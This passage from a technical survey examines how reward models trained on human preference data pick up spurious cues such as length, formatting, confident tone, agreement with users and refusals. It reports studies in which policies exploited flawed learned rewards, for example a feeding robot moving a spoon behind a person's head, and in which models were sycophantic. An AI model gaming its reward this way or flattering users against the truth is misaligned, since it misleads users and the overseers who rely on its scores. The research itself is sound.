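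Leaving out a random error term, let the probability that the rater prefers the first response be

P(C = 1) = σ(b·S + a·A + c)

If a is 0, the artifact has no effect on the choice. Now take the extreme case in which S and A are perfectly correlated, so that A = k·S + m for some positive k. Then

b·S = (b − k)·S + k·S = (b − k)·S + A − m

The left side gives the artifact no weight and the right side gives it a weight of 1, but both predict the same probability for every pair. For example, when k = 2, m = 0 and b = 3, the formulas 3S, S + A and 1.5A always agree, even though 1.5A has no quality term. More pairs of the same kind would not help us choose between the formulas.

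In real data, the correlation is rarely perfect. For example, the better response might also be the longer one in 800 of 1,000 pairs. One group of raters picks the better response 90% of the time, without considering length. A second group ignores quality and picks the longer response 74% of the time. The table shows how many times each group picks the longer response.

| | Raters who follow quality | Raters who follow length |
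|---|---|---|
| Better response is longer (800 pairs) | 720 | 592 |
| Better response is shorter (200 pairs) | 20 | 148 |
| All 1,000 pairs | 740 | 740 |

A program that always predicts "the longer one" is right 74% of the time for both groups, so we can't tell from this score why the raters chose as they did. We can't tell from the 800 pairs where the better response is also longer, either. The groups do differ there, picking the longer response 90% and 74% of the time, but raters who chose by length 90% of the time would pick the same number of longer responses (720) as the raters who follow quality. The two explanations predict opposite choices only in the other 200 pairs, where the raters who follow quality pick the longer response 10% of the time and the other group picks it 74% of the time.

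To find those 200 pairs, someone has to know which response is better without relying on the raters' choices. That's possible in mathematics, where there may be an answer key, but much harder for advice about a difficult colleague. There may also be very few such pairs. If quality and length agreed in 990 of the 1,000, only the other ten could be used to tell their effects apart.

The result also depends on whether the reward model can detect which response is better. If it can, it fits the first group's choices best by using quality and giving length no weight. If it can't, it fits them best by giving the longer response a bonus of log(0.74/0.26), or about 1.05 points. It would then reward length even though none of these raters cared about it.

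### Correct labels and a bad reward

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, showed that this can happen without human raters. They used three simulated robot tasks, each with a known true reward: reaching a target, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on someone's arm. They generated a range of good and bad attempts by making an expert robot policy act at random some of the time. They compared attempts in pairs and labelled the one with the higher true reward as preferred. In the main experiment, the labels were therefore correct, and the reward model had all the information it needed.

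They trained each reward model on 52,326 pairs, tested it on new pairs, and trained a policy to maximise its score. For comparison, they trained another policy on the true reward.

| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new pairs (%) | Success with learned reward (%) | Success with true reward (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6 | 10.0 | 82.7 |
| Feeding | 97.6 | 60.3 | 99.0 |
| Scratching | 92.8 | 1.3 | 97.0 |

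The learned reward gave the failing policies higher scores than the successful ones, so weak policy training doesn't explain the failures. In the feeding task, nearly all the sampled attempts brought the spoon toward the mouth from in front of the face. The reward model should have learned to favor a shorter distance between spoon and mouth, but it learned to favor a lower signed difference, which becomes negative once the spoon passes the mouth. The two measures agree as long as the spoon stays in front. The policy learned to move the spoon behind the person's head, which scored higher than feeding them.

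In Movva and colleagues' terms, this cue came from the response distribution, because the sampled attempts seldom included a spoon behind the head. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites the experiments to support its view that reward models can generalise badly even from correctly labelled data, which it lists as a fundamental problem. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this problem "reward confusion".

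Removing irrelevant inputs from the reward model helped in some cases. In the reaching task, the robot had learned to fold its arm and spin, partly because speed was correlated with reward in the training data. Its performance improved greatly once the reward model could no longer use joint angles and speeds. In the feeding task, removing irrelevant inputs made little difference, because the reward model had learned the wrong relationship between reward and the spoon's position relative to the mouth, an input it needed.

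Hiding information about the food from the reward model for feeding reduced success from 97% to 4%. The resulting policy brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time with the same information hidden. A language reward model may be in a similar position when it can't check whether a statement is true and has to rely on how confident the statement sounds.

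Tien and colleagues also tried imperfect labels. Randomly flipping 10% of them, for example, made the policies much worse, while accuracy on new pairs stayed high. The policies were also much worse when the simulated rater made no mistakes but skipped any pair in which both attempts were poor, even though accuracy was at least as high as with complete data. *HelpSteer3-Preference* applies a somewhat similar filter, dropping a pair if any rater marks "Neither response is valid". It is hard to predict from the robot tasks whether this filter does any harm in language data.

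These experiments show that correct labels and high accuracy on new pairs don't guarantee a good reward, but not how often language reward models fail this way. The reward models tested were small networks that took robot positions and speeds as input, and they lacked the general knowledge that a pretrained language model starts with.

### Does the prompt separate quality from artifacts?

*RRM*'s graph separates quality from artifacts by whether a feature depends on the prompt, which doesn't quite match what people want. A fluent answer is better than a garbled one whatever the question, and a courteous answer is nearly always better than a rude one. A reader can judge fluency and courtesy without seeing the prompt, so on a literal reading they belong to A, which Liu and colleagues want the reward model to ignore. Their own examples of artifacts are less controversial, mostly length, formatting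 and stock phrases. But they put the graph into practice by adding training pairs, and in some of these neither response has anything to do with the prompt. They label all such pairs as ties, even if one response is more fluent or polite than the other.

Fluency arguably belongs in S, since a fluent answer meets the need behind the prompt better than a garbled one. But then S is no longer the part of the preference that requires the prompt, and the graph doesn't show which prompt-free features belong in it. The tie labels may also do less harm than they seem to, because the original pairs are still in the training data. A reward model could therefore learn that fluency counts only when an answer is on topic, which is fairly sensible.

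Some features that few developers would want to reward also depend on the prompt. One is sycophancy, which Ng and colleagues describe as agreement with the user's stated views regardless of correctness. A reward model can't detect such agreement without reading what the user said, so checking whether a feature depends on the prompt doesn't reliably separate artifacts from qualities worth rewarding.

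Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, tried to measure directly how well a response fits its prompt. They trained a decoder to reconstruct a numerical representation of the prompt from the response alone, reasoning that a response that addresses the prompt should reveal what the prompt was. They tested it on 300 pairs covering helpfulness, mathematics and safety. The decoder favored the response raters had chosen over a stylistic rewrite of it 87.7% of the time, but it favored the chosen response over the rejected one no more often than chance.

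Lu and colleagues see the coin-toss result as a strength, because it means their score adds something the labels don't contain. But it also shows that this kind of fit has little to do with the choices raters make. Both responses in a pair are usually on topic. In an example from *RRM*, the question is what CPU stands for in computing, and the responses are "Central Processing Unit" and "Central Policy Unit". Both make the question easy to guess, but only the first is correct.

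Safety data are even more difficult, because refusing a harmful request can look off topic while a dangerous answer fits the request very well. Lu and colleagues therefore turn off their score when it disagrees too strongly with the label.

*RewardExplainer* (2026), a method for explaining reward models' preferences, classifies features in a way closer to ordinary judgment. It instructs a language model to count clarity, correctness and relevance as genuine improvements, and to treat length, formatting and confidence as possible shortcuts when they attract reward without a proportional gain in substance. This correctly classes clarity as an improvement, even though a reader can often judge it without the prompt. However, someone still has to judge how much substance a feature such as a numbered list adds.

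## How much of a preference label can be predicted without the prompt?

A classifier can correctly label about two thirds of SNLI's hypotheses without the premise. In the equivalent test for preference data, a classifier is given the two responses but not the prompt, and predicts which response the rater chose.

Movva and colleagues ran a simple version of this test. They used an embedding model to turn each response into 1,536 numbers representing its meaning. They subtracted one response's numbers from the other's and fitted a logistic regression, a linear classifier, to predict the choice. They then repeated this with the prompt added to the input. For comparison, they also fine-tuned a reward model with 3 billion parameters. The table gives AUCs (0.5 is guessing) for five of their datasets.

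| Dataset | Where the preferences come from | Responses only | Prompt added | Fine-tuned reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Visitors to a site that compares chatbots | 0.712 | 0.713 | 0.716 |
| Community Alignment | Raters in conversations about values | 0.711 | 0.715 | 0.769 |
| HH-RLHF | Raters judging helpfulness and harmlessness | 0.647 | 0.645 | 0.789 |
| PRISM | Raters in conversations about values | 0.674 | 0.687 | 0.722 |
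| Reddit | Upvotes on comments | 0.770 | 0.762 | 0.833 |

Adding the prompt made little difference on any of the five, and the AUC fell slightly on two of them. Without the prompt, the linear classifier achieved about three quarters of the reward model's average improvement over guessing.

A linear classifier trained on the difference between two responses' features can make little use of the prompt. Anything the prompt contributes equally to both responses' features cancels in the subtraction, as a prompt-only term does in the Bradley–Terry loss. The classifier also gives each feature one fixed weight, so it can't easily learn that a numbered list suits a recipe but not a letter of condolence. When Movva and colleagues added interaction terms, which let the weights vary with the prompt, the average AUC across their datasets rose from 0.717 to 0.726, and the AUC on HH-RLHF rose from 0.647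 to 0.674.

HH-RLHF also has the widest gap between the response-only classifier and the reward model. Some of that gap may come from the prompt, but the reward model is also much better at processing the responses. A cleaner comparison would fine-tune the same reward model with and without the prompts. The figures apply only to fairly subjective conversations, because Movva and colleagues first removed mathematics, coding and other questions with objectively correct answers.

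### Why the responses can be enough

If a full reward model predicts 72% of the labels in a dataset where chance is 50%, and a response-only model predicts 68%, the response-only model keeps 18 of the full model's 22 points above chance. On SNLI, the hypothesis-only classifier kept about 33 of the 52 points that DIIN, the best full model in the same study, gained over always choosing the most common label. The share is higher for the hypothetical preference data, but they are not necessarily worse than SNLI, because a response can legitimately reveal a good deal about its label, while an NLI hypothesis alone should reveal almost nothing.

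One reason a preference label can be predicted without the prompt is that responses differ in general quality, such as fluency or accuracy. If one response gives the boiling point of water at sea level as 100°C and the other gives 90°C, a classifier that has learned some physics can pick the accurate one without seeing the question.

A classifier may also be able to infer the prompt from the responses. Movva and colleagues point out that a response beginning "For a trip to Rome under $1000" reveals what the user asked for. If the other response recommends a palace hotel, the classifier can detect that it ignores the budget. Two responses may reveal more about the prompt than one does, since whatever they have in common probably comes from the prompt.

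Or the raters may have left an artifact, such as a habit of picking the longer response when they are in a hurry.

The 68% could come from any mixture of general quality, guessable prompts and artifacts. The 4-point gap also doesn't measure how much the full model uses the prompt, because the full model can read from the prompt what the response-only model has to guess from the response. Changing the prompt instead of hiding it helps separate these explanations.

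In a swapped-prompt test, the full model receives the same two responses with an unrelated prompt. A preference based on general quality or on an artifact should persist. One based on fit to the original prompt should weaken, because the new prompt contradicts it. Suppose the model still picks the originally chosen response 60% of the time. About 10 of its 22 points then come from general quality or artifacts, and about 12 from the prompt. Hiding the prompt cost only 4 points, so the response-only model probably made up the other 8 by guessing it. (This assumes that the two models learned much the same things, which they may not have.)

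In a reversed-prompt test, someone writes a new prompt that makes the rejected response the better one. If the chosen response is a full recipe and the rejected one just names a dish, the new prompt might ask for a dinner idea in three words. Some pairs can't be reversed, because no ordinary prompt favours a garbled or false response, and their labels mostly reflect general quality. On the remaining pairs, a model that ignores the prompt keeps its original choices, so an accuracy of 68% becomes 32%. A model that judges only how well each response fits the prompt would do about as well as before. If a model given both the prompt and the responses falls from 72% to 58%, features of the responses are still leading it to the wrong choice, and artifacts are the most likely cause.

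| Why the chosen response wins | Prompt hidden | Unrelated prompt | Reversed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| General quality | Preference stays | Preference stays | No ordinary prompt does this |
| Guessable prompt | Preference stays | Preference weakens | Preference switches |
| Artifact | Preference stays | Preference stays | Preference stays, wrongly |

A low response-only score wouldn't clear a dataset, since some cues, such as agreement with the user's opinion, involve the prompt.

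### Solutions that restate the problem

Math problems are a good example of prompts that can be guessed from the response. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) studied math reward models trained on solutions marked correct or incorrect, not on preference pairs. A language model wrote several solutions to each problem, the reward model picked one, and Xu and colleagues measured how often the pick was correct. They then repeated the test without showing the reward model the problem statement, and again with the statement of a different problem. The table gives average accuracy (%) over four sets of problems.

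| Writer of the solutions | Reward model | No selection | Right problem | No problem | Wrong problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, 16 solutions | Skywork 1.5B | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, 16 solutions | Skywork 7B | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 64.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 8 solutions | Llama 3.1 8B, judges the outcome | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 8 solutions | Llama 3.1 8B, judges each step | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |

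With Qwen's solutions, selection added only 2 or 3 points, and hiding the problem from the reward models reduced that gain by at most 0.4 points. The Llama results are more informative because selection added 8 to 10 points there. The two reward models kept 71% and 77% of that gain when the problem was hidden, and none of it when they were given the wrong problem.

Xu and colleagues conclude that these reward models mostly check whether a solution is coherent and depend little on understanding the problem. But their results also suggest that the models use the problem statement when it is present and can score solutions fairly well without it. A worked solution usually repeats the quantities in the problem ("3 boxes of 12 eggs make 36 eggs"), so a reader can reconstruct much of the problem and check the arithmetic. When Xu and colleagues replaced the numbers in the problem with random ones,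 the scores changed more than when they removed the problem altogether, especially on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Random numbers would not have changed the scores if the models ignored the problem.

The decoder that Lu and colleagues built offers a way to measure how much of the prompt a response gives away. It works in three steps:

1. A language model reads the response, and a second network reduces its internal activity to a small set of active features.
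2. A linear formula uses those features to predict the language model's internal representation of the prompt.
3. The score is the squared distance between the predicted representation and the real one, so a lower score means that the response reveals more about its prompt.

Lu and colleagues trained the decoder on 20,000 prompts with four responses each. They expected the four responses to reflect the same request but differ in style, so the decoder would learn to ignore style. This decoder favoured the original response over a longer or more sycophantic rewrite 87.7% of the time, compared with 79.3% for a decoder trained on one response per prompt. Using 80,000 prompts with one response each raised the latter figure only to 83.3%.

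An auditor could use such a decoder to sort preference pairs by how well their responses reveal the prompt. If a response-only model did well on the revealing pairs and poorly on the others, guessable prompts would be a likely explanation for its success. But recovering the prompt isn't enough to predict the label, as the decoder's chance-level results on chosen and rejected responses show. The model would also have to work out which response better serves the guessed prompt.

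### Missing images and missing endings

The clearest evidence of an artifact comes from reward models that judge answers about images. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained such models on three preference datasets, with and without the images. The text-only models were still given the question and the two answers.

When images were removed from both training and testing, accuracy on new pairs from the same dataset fell from 87.1% to 85.4% for VLFeedback, from 100% to 99.5% for POVID and from 87.0% to 85.5% for RLHF-V. Common sense is enough to reject some answers, because they are implausible whatever the picture shows, but this can hardly explain the 99.5% accuracy on POVID.

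In POVID, the cause is that the rejected answers, like SNLI's contradictions, were made to fit a label. The dataset's builders took standard answers and inserted hallucinations, meaning details that aren't in the picture. These often described things the question hadn't asked about, so a model could learn to mark down irrelevant description without checking the answer against the image.

Li and colleagues then tested each model on the other two datasets. General quality should carry over between datasets, but an artifact of how one dataset was built often won't. Average accuracy fell from 91.4% to 68.1% even for models that were given the images, and one trained on POVID scored 47.8% in one test, slightly below chance. They also split each unfamiliar test set into pairs the text-only model got right and pairs it got wrong. The model with images was on average 39.5 points more accurate on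 the first group. A gap that large suggests that the models rely on text-only cues even when they have the picture, although some of the pairs in the second group may simply be harder.

Length explains little of the text-only models' accuracy. The chosen answer was longer in 31.5% of POVID's pairs and 67.8% of RLHF-V's, but accuracy fell only slightly when Li and colleagues balanced the test sets for length.

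Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Preference Signals*, kept the prompt but trained reward models on only the first part of each response. They tested the models on RewardBench, a public collection of preference pairs for comparing reward models. With Skywork's preference data, accuracy was 75.9% after training on whole responses, 76.4% with the first 40% of each response and 69.9% with the first quarter. On test pairs from another dataset, UltraFeedback, average accuracy was 88% with either the whole response or the first half, and 71% with the first tenth.

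Qi and colleagues warn that models trained on such data may learn only a shallow kind of alignment. But openings often contain the answer. In their example, the user asks whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger, and the first sentence of each response is enough to tell which one is right. Refusals also tend to come at the start. Truncation doesn't rule out a length cue either, because halving both responses leaves the longer one longer. A reward model can therefore learn to prefer length from truncated pairs as easily as from whole ones.

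The result for a third dataset, RLHFlow, is harder to explain. Training on half-responses raised the RewardBench score from 66.0% to 72.2%. Accuracy on reasoning rose from 59.8% to 83.7%, while accuracy on ordinary chat fell by 2.5 points. The second halves may have contained misleading cues, but Qi and colleagues give only one figure for each setting, so the increase may be partly due to chance.

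### When the prompt is the wrong one

Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, explain why ordinary training lets a reward model neglect the prompt. There are so many possible responses that a given pair rarely appears in a dataset with more than one prompt. The training data therefore rarely includes a second prompt for which the other response is the right choice, and the model can lower its loss by widening the gap between the two scores whether or not it uses the prompt.

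One study tested a public reward model, QRM-Llama3-8B, on pairs from two of its training datasets. The study replaced each prompt with others from the same dataset and recalculated the gap between the two responses' scores. The gaps stayed centred on their original values.

*Poolwise* (2026) seems to contradict this. It used reward models to score each response with its own prompt and with four random ones. The models scored the right prompt highest 94% to 97% of the time, where guessing would give 20%. When a fixed reply replaced the response, the figure fell to between 19% and 21%, so the models weren't just giving higher scores to certain prompts.

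The two results are compatible because an unrelated prompt makes both responses irrelevant. Suppose two responses score 5 and 3 with their own prompt, and −4 and −6 with an unrelated one. The mismatch lowers both scores by 9 points, so the gap stays at 2 points and the reward model still prefers the first response.

Smaller departures from the topic are harder to detect. Lu and colleagues made two long rewrites of each response, one that stayed on topic and one that drifted slightly from the question. An ordinary reward model with 9 billion parameters preferred the on-topic version in 50.0% of the helpfulness pairs, which is chance level. Including the decoder's score in training raised this to 64.2%.

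Mao and colleagues also split the gap between two responses into a prompt-free part and a prompt-related part. The prompt-free part is the number g that satisfies

average over prompts x of σ(gap(x) − g) = 1/2

where gap(x) is the first response's score minus the second's under prompt x. Once g has been subtracted, the model has no overall leaning towards either response. For example, if three equally likely prompts give gaps of 3, 1 and −1, then g is 1, and the prompt-related parts are 2, 0 and −2. The left side always falls as g rises, so a computer can find g by repeatedly halving the range in which it must lie.

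The average gives more weight to prompts that are more likely to have produced the two responses. When the responses make the prompt easy to guess, as when both discuss cheap trips to Rome, nearly all the weight falls on prompts about that topic. The gap will hardly vary between those prompts, so the method will count nearly all of it as prompt-free, even if the reward model relied heavily on the budget in the prompt. A large prompt-free part therefore doesn't establish that the model has learned an artifact.

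Swapping in a random prompt has the opposite weakness. Someone who asks for a poem and receives two essays about exercise has little reason to prefer either, so it isn't clear how far apart the reward model should score them. It would hardly be a mistake for the model to still favour the clearer essay.

### Prompts that change the right answer

A reversed prompt avoids this difficulty because one of the responses is still a good answer. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) is a benchmark of this kind, built from 1,097 requests. For each request, language models wrote four responses that differed in features such as formality, length and technical detail. A language model then read all four and wrote a separate prompt to suit each one. If the request is to define armed robbery, a terse, formal response suits someone who wants a precise legal definition, while a casual, wordy one suits someone preparing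 a safety workshop for teenagers.

A reward model that ignored the prompt would score exactly 50% when choosing between two responses that are each right under one prompt and wrong under the other. It would score 25% when picking the best response from a set of four. Zhou and Li tested 24 reward models, and the best scores were 69.97% on pairs and 49.27% on sets of four.

These scores show that the best reward models use the prompt to choose between relevant responses, but the pairwise result makes them look better at this than they are. A model gets both comparisons right if it switches its choice correctly when the prompt changes, and one right if it chooses the same response both times. A model that never got both wrong would score 70% by switching correctly in only 40% of cases and choosing the same response in the other 60%.

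Artifacts may not fully explain why reward models keep preferring the same response when the prompt changes. Zhou and Li checked the mathematics and code for correctness, but a terse response may still leave out something useful, so the longer one may be better overall even when the user wants brevity. A language model also wrote each prompt to fit a particular response, so, as in NLI datasets, the two may share words that let a reward model match them without understanding the request. One could estimate how much this helps by testing whether a program that only counts shared words beats 50% on the same pairs.

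## Which cues do raters' own judgments leave in the labels?

A response-only test measures how well the responses alone predict the label, but it doesn't identify the features responsible. To find them, researchers can search existing data for features that correlate with raters' choices, or change a feature and see whether raters judge the text differently. Only an experiment can show that a feature influences raters, and even then the change may alter something else in the text. Movva and colleagues point out that a reward model can learn a feature that correlates with raters' choices whether or not it influences them.

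### Finding cues nobody thought to look for

Most studies begin with a list of suspected cues and miss any that aren't on it. Movva and colleagues derive the features from the data instead, with a method called WIMHF (the initials of their paper's title). It has three steps:

1. The method starts, like the response-only classifier, with the difference between the two responses' embeddings. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds its input from a few features, then learns 32 features that describe these differences. Only about four are active in any one pair, and the sign of each shows which response has more of it.
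2. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes what separates the responses, for example "uses emojis". A second model applies the description to 300 other pairs. The feature stays in the analysis only if these judgments correlate significantly with its values, and about 20 of the 32 pass.
3. A logistic regression estimates how each feature relates to the raters' choices:

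P(first response preferred) = σ(α + β·z + γ·ℓ)

Here z is the value of the feature and ℓ is the difference in word count between the responses. Including ℓ keeps a feature from getting a high β merely because longer responses have more of it.

On the five datasets in the earlier table, the sparse features predicted raters' choices with an average AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a fine-tuned reward model. That is about two thirds of the reward model's advantage over guessing. The share was 93% on LMArena and 30% on HH-RLHF. A short list of features therefore explains most of what a reward model can learn from LMArena's votes, but much less of what it can learn from HH-RLHF.

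Some raters for Community Alignment wrote down why they chose a response. A language model judged that 60.4% of these explanations matched at least one of the pair's four active features. For four random inactive features, the figure was 33.3%, so the matching was fairly loose, but the gap is large.

The table gives some of the features and the change in a response's predicted win rate, in percentage points, with length held constant.

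| Dataset | Feature | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Markdown formatting (headings, lists, bold type) | +19 |
| LMArena | Cautious, noncommittal framing | −21 |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions | −8 |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
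| Community Alignment | Prose instead of lists | −48 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Informal language or slang | +7 |

Raters' preferences differ considerably between datasets. Movva and colleagues used a language model to look for the same features in 10,000 pairs from each dataset. Flippant jokes made a response more likely to be preferred on Reddit and LMArena but less likely on HH-RLHF. LMArena's voters liked an informal tone, while PRISM's raters disliked it more than any other feature in the comparison. Developers often mix such datasets, so one reward model may be trained on opposite preferences.

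The correlation between sustainability and rejection in Community Alignment can mislead, because the raters were probably punishing irrelevance. Many of the rejected responses brought up sustainability when nobody had asked. One user wanted stylish outfits for a formal event, and the rejected response said sustainability should come first and suggested renting or buying second-hand. The raters don't seem hostile to the environment, since 75% of them described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. But a reward model trained on their choices might still learn to mark down sustainability itself, even for a user who asks how to dress sustainably.

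### Length, lists and bold type

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, counted formatting in 49,865 response pairs from LMArena, then called Chatbot Arena. The preferred responses averaged 192 words and the others 160. Bold type appeared in 7.6% of preferred responses and 4.5% of the others, and lists in 38.8% and 31.7%. Emojis and links were also slightly more common in the preferred responses, by about a tenth of a percentage point (0.73% against 0.62% for emojis), although Zhang and colleagues say that people don't share GPT-4's preference for them.

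These are only correlations. LMArena's responses come from more than 70 language models, and the better models may also write longer answers and use more bold type. WIMHF's +19 points for Markdown show that formatting has an advantage apart from length, but the regression doesn't control for quality.

*From Lists to Emojis* describes human evaluators as strongly biased towards such formats, but the counts don't support a claim that strong. Zhang and colleagues made 200 pairs for each formatting feature that differed only in that feature, but they showed these pairs to GPT-4 and other automated judges, not to people.

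A proper test of length bias also needs two versions of a response with the same content, one wordier than the other. Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) made such versions in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, but used them to test reward models rather than people. They cite earlier work for the claim that people also prefer longer responses when the content is the same.

Raters also seem to like length only up to a point. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked crowdworkers to score answers from 1 to 5. Scores rose with length until the answers began to repeat themselves, and then fell. This would fit a rater who takes length as a sign of effort until the padding becomes obvious, but it is hard to reconcile with one who always prefers the longer answer.

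Some of the preference for lists is real. One Community Alignment rater, choosing between plans for a bicycle tour down the Californian coast, said that the list made the route easier to read and understand. Movva and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each rater and found that raters differed more over prose versus lists than over any other feature. Lists were much more popular overall, but an estimated 18% of raters preferred paragraphs. A reward model that scores responses the same way for everyone will favor lists for those raters too.

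### Confident tone

Hosking and colleagues tested the effect of confidence by having five language models write news summaries, product descriptions and answers to how-to questions, with a hidden instruction that varied the tone. In one version, they told the model to respond "in a cautious, defensive and uncertain way", and in another, to respond authoritatively and persuasively. Crowdworkers marked errors in the outputs, and Hosking and colleagues checked 300 outputs themselves, as the experts. The table shows how many outputs each group marked as containing a factual error, excluding refusals.

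| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers (%) | Experts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1 | 12.5 |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3 | 20.3 |
| Assertive | 2.2 | 24.6 |

Crowdworkers marked errors more than half as often as experts did in cautious answers, about a fifth as often in ordinary ones, and less than a tenth as often in assertive ones. Experts marked the most errors in the assertive answers, where crowdworkers marked the fewest.

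The crowdworkers were told to check facts with Google or Wikipedia, but they probably had little time to do so. They earned £0.60 for each pair of answers, and median pay was over £13 an hour, so the typical worker spent less than three minutes checking two answers for seven kinds of error.

This is the best evidence here that a cue changes people's judgments, despite some weaknesses. The experts judged 300 outputs across five writing styles, so each of their percentages comes from about 60 outputs or fewer, and they knew what the study was about. The instruction also changed more than tone, since cautious answers tended to be shorter and make fewer factual claims, which may be why they had fewer errors. These weaknesses don't easily explain why the crowdworkers missed a larger share of the errors in assertive answers.

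The crowdworkers marked errors rather than choosing between responses, so applying the result on missed errors to preference labels is an inference, though a plausible one. Separate groups of crowdworkers rated the outputs for quality and for assertiveness, and the two ratings had a correlation of 0.68. Hosking and colleagues note that causation could run in either direction, because good answers may sound more assertive.

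Raters also have trouble judging each criterion separately. As an attention check, the crowdworkers were shown some answers that had been written for a different request. They correctly marked these as irrelevant, but they also marked more factual errors in them, even though the instructions said to judge facts regardless of the request. A bad first impression seems to have affected their other judgments. Similarly, a rater who is asked only which response is better may judge the rest of a response more favourably because it opens confidently.

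Checking answers for errors can change how much each kind of error affects a rater's overall score. Hosking and colleagues collected overall scores from people who had just checked the answers for errors and from people who hadn't. The scores from those who had checked were more closely related to nearly every kind of error. Among those who hadn't, factual errors lowered the overall score much less than refusals did.

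Raters don't always favour confidence. In the WIMHF results, LMArena's voters and HH-RLHF's raters marked down hedging and uncertainty, but PRISM's raters, who were often discussing religion or abortion, marked down both definitive opinions and refusals to give an opinion. They seem to have wanted the model to engage with the topic without taking sides.

### Agreement with the user

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for sycophancy in 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. GPT-4 compared the responses in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and whether the response matched the user's beliefs. Each feature φ was 1 if the first response had more of it, −1 if the second did and 0 if neither did. They then fitted

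P(first response preferred) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

The model correctly predicted 71.3% of new choices from these 23 features, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. No feature changed the probability by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features, though not always the most predictive, and truthfulness helped too.

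The regression separates the effect of agreement from the effects of the other 22 features, but not from those of features it leaves out. It also doesn't distinguish agreement with a user who is right from agreement with one who is wrong. If a user says that water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain, a good response will agree.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a language model to judge whether each user claim was valid and to grade each response from 0 (strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation). The grader matched the majority human label on 275 of 299 examples. The table's last column is calculated from their figures and leaves out pairs in which the responses were equally agreeable.

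| Dataset | Chosen response more agreeable (%) | Equal (%) | Less agreeable (%) | Gap (points) | More agreeable response wins (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5 | 39.6 | 24.9 | +10.6 | 59 |
| LMArena | 28.4 | 51.8 | 19.8 | +8.6 | 59 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8 | 69.8 | 14.3 | +1.5 | 52 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often strongest where agreement is appropriate. HH-RLHF fits this fairly well, with a gap of 14.5 points when the user made a valid factual claim and 3.4 points when the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal one. LMArena does not fit, since the corresponding gaps were 14.2 and 23.4 points. Its voters favoured agreement most on invalid moral or interpersonal claims, such as when a user who has treated someone badly wants to be told otherwise. In Community Alignment the gap for these claims was −2.3 points,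 so the raters slightly preferred the response that pushed back.

The annotation protocols may explain part of the difference. LMArena's voters judge answers to their own messages, HH-RLHF's crowdworkers had to choose as if they had written the requests, and Community Alignment recruited people in five countries for a study of values. But the responses differ too, so we can't attribute all of it to the protocols. The gaps also aren't adjusted for length or tone.

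Sharma and colleagues also ran an experiment with 266 common misconceptions. For each one, crowdworkers chose between a response that corrected the misconception and explained why it was wrong, and a persuasive response that agreed with it. The persuasive response was the one a reward model scored highest out of 4,096 attempts. The crowdworkers, who couldn't look anything up, usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for the harder misconceptions.

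Sharma and colleagues note that those crowdworkers did not hold the misconceptions themselves. The experiment therefore tests whether a skilful argument for a falsehood can fool a rater, which is closer to the problem of confident tone. It doesn't test whether raters reward a response for agreeing with their own views. The evidence that they do is still correlational, and LMArena's votes are probably the most relevant because the voter is also the user.

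### Refusals

The largest effect WIMHF found in LMArena was the 31-point penalty for refusing. Movva and colleagues read the pairs in which this feature was strongest and found that most of the refusals were correct responses to toxic requests, and that the other response often contained the unsafe material. Voters nearly always chose the unsafe response. They also disfavoured responses that avoided sexual content, even when pairs containing an explicit refusal were excluded.

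LMArena's voters write their own requests, which makes this result less surprising. Someone who asks for an explicit story will rarely vote for a response that declines to write one. HH-RLHF's raters were partly judging harmlessness, and they marked down responses that engaged with violent or illegal requests by 14 points.

Refusal is therefore hard to classify as a spurious or legitimate cue. LMArena's votes probably reflect what the voters wanted. That makes refusal a legitimate reason for a low score if the label is supposed to measure user satisfaction, but the votes are misleading if it is supposed to measure what a developer should release. When the request is harmless, nearly everyone agrees that refusing is a fault. In the quality scores that Hosking and colleagues collected, refusing a reasonable request lowered an answer's score more than any other error.

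A reward model trained only on LMArena would have trouble learning the difference, because refusals lose there in both cases.

### Favoured words

Language models overuse certain words, most famously "delve", and one theory is that they learned this from raters' preferences. The evidence on "delve" is against that theory. In Juzek and Ward's earlier study, *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), participants in India compared scientific abstracts that ChatGPT had written with and without overused words. The 607 ratings showed no significant preference overall, but when "delve" appeared in the first sentence, participants preferred the version without the overused words.

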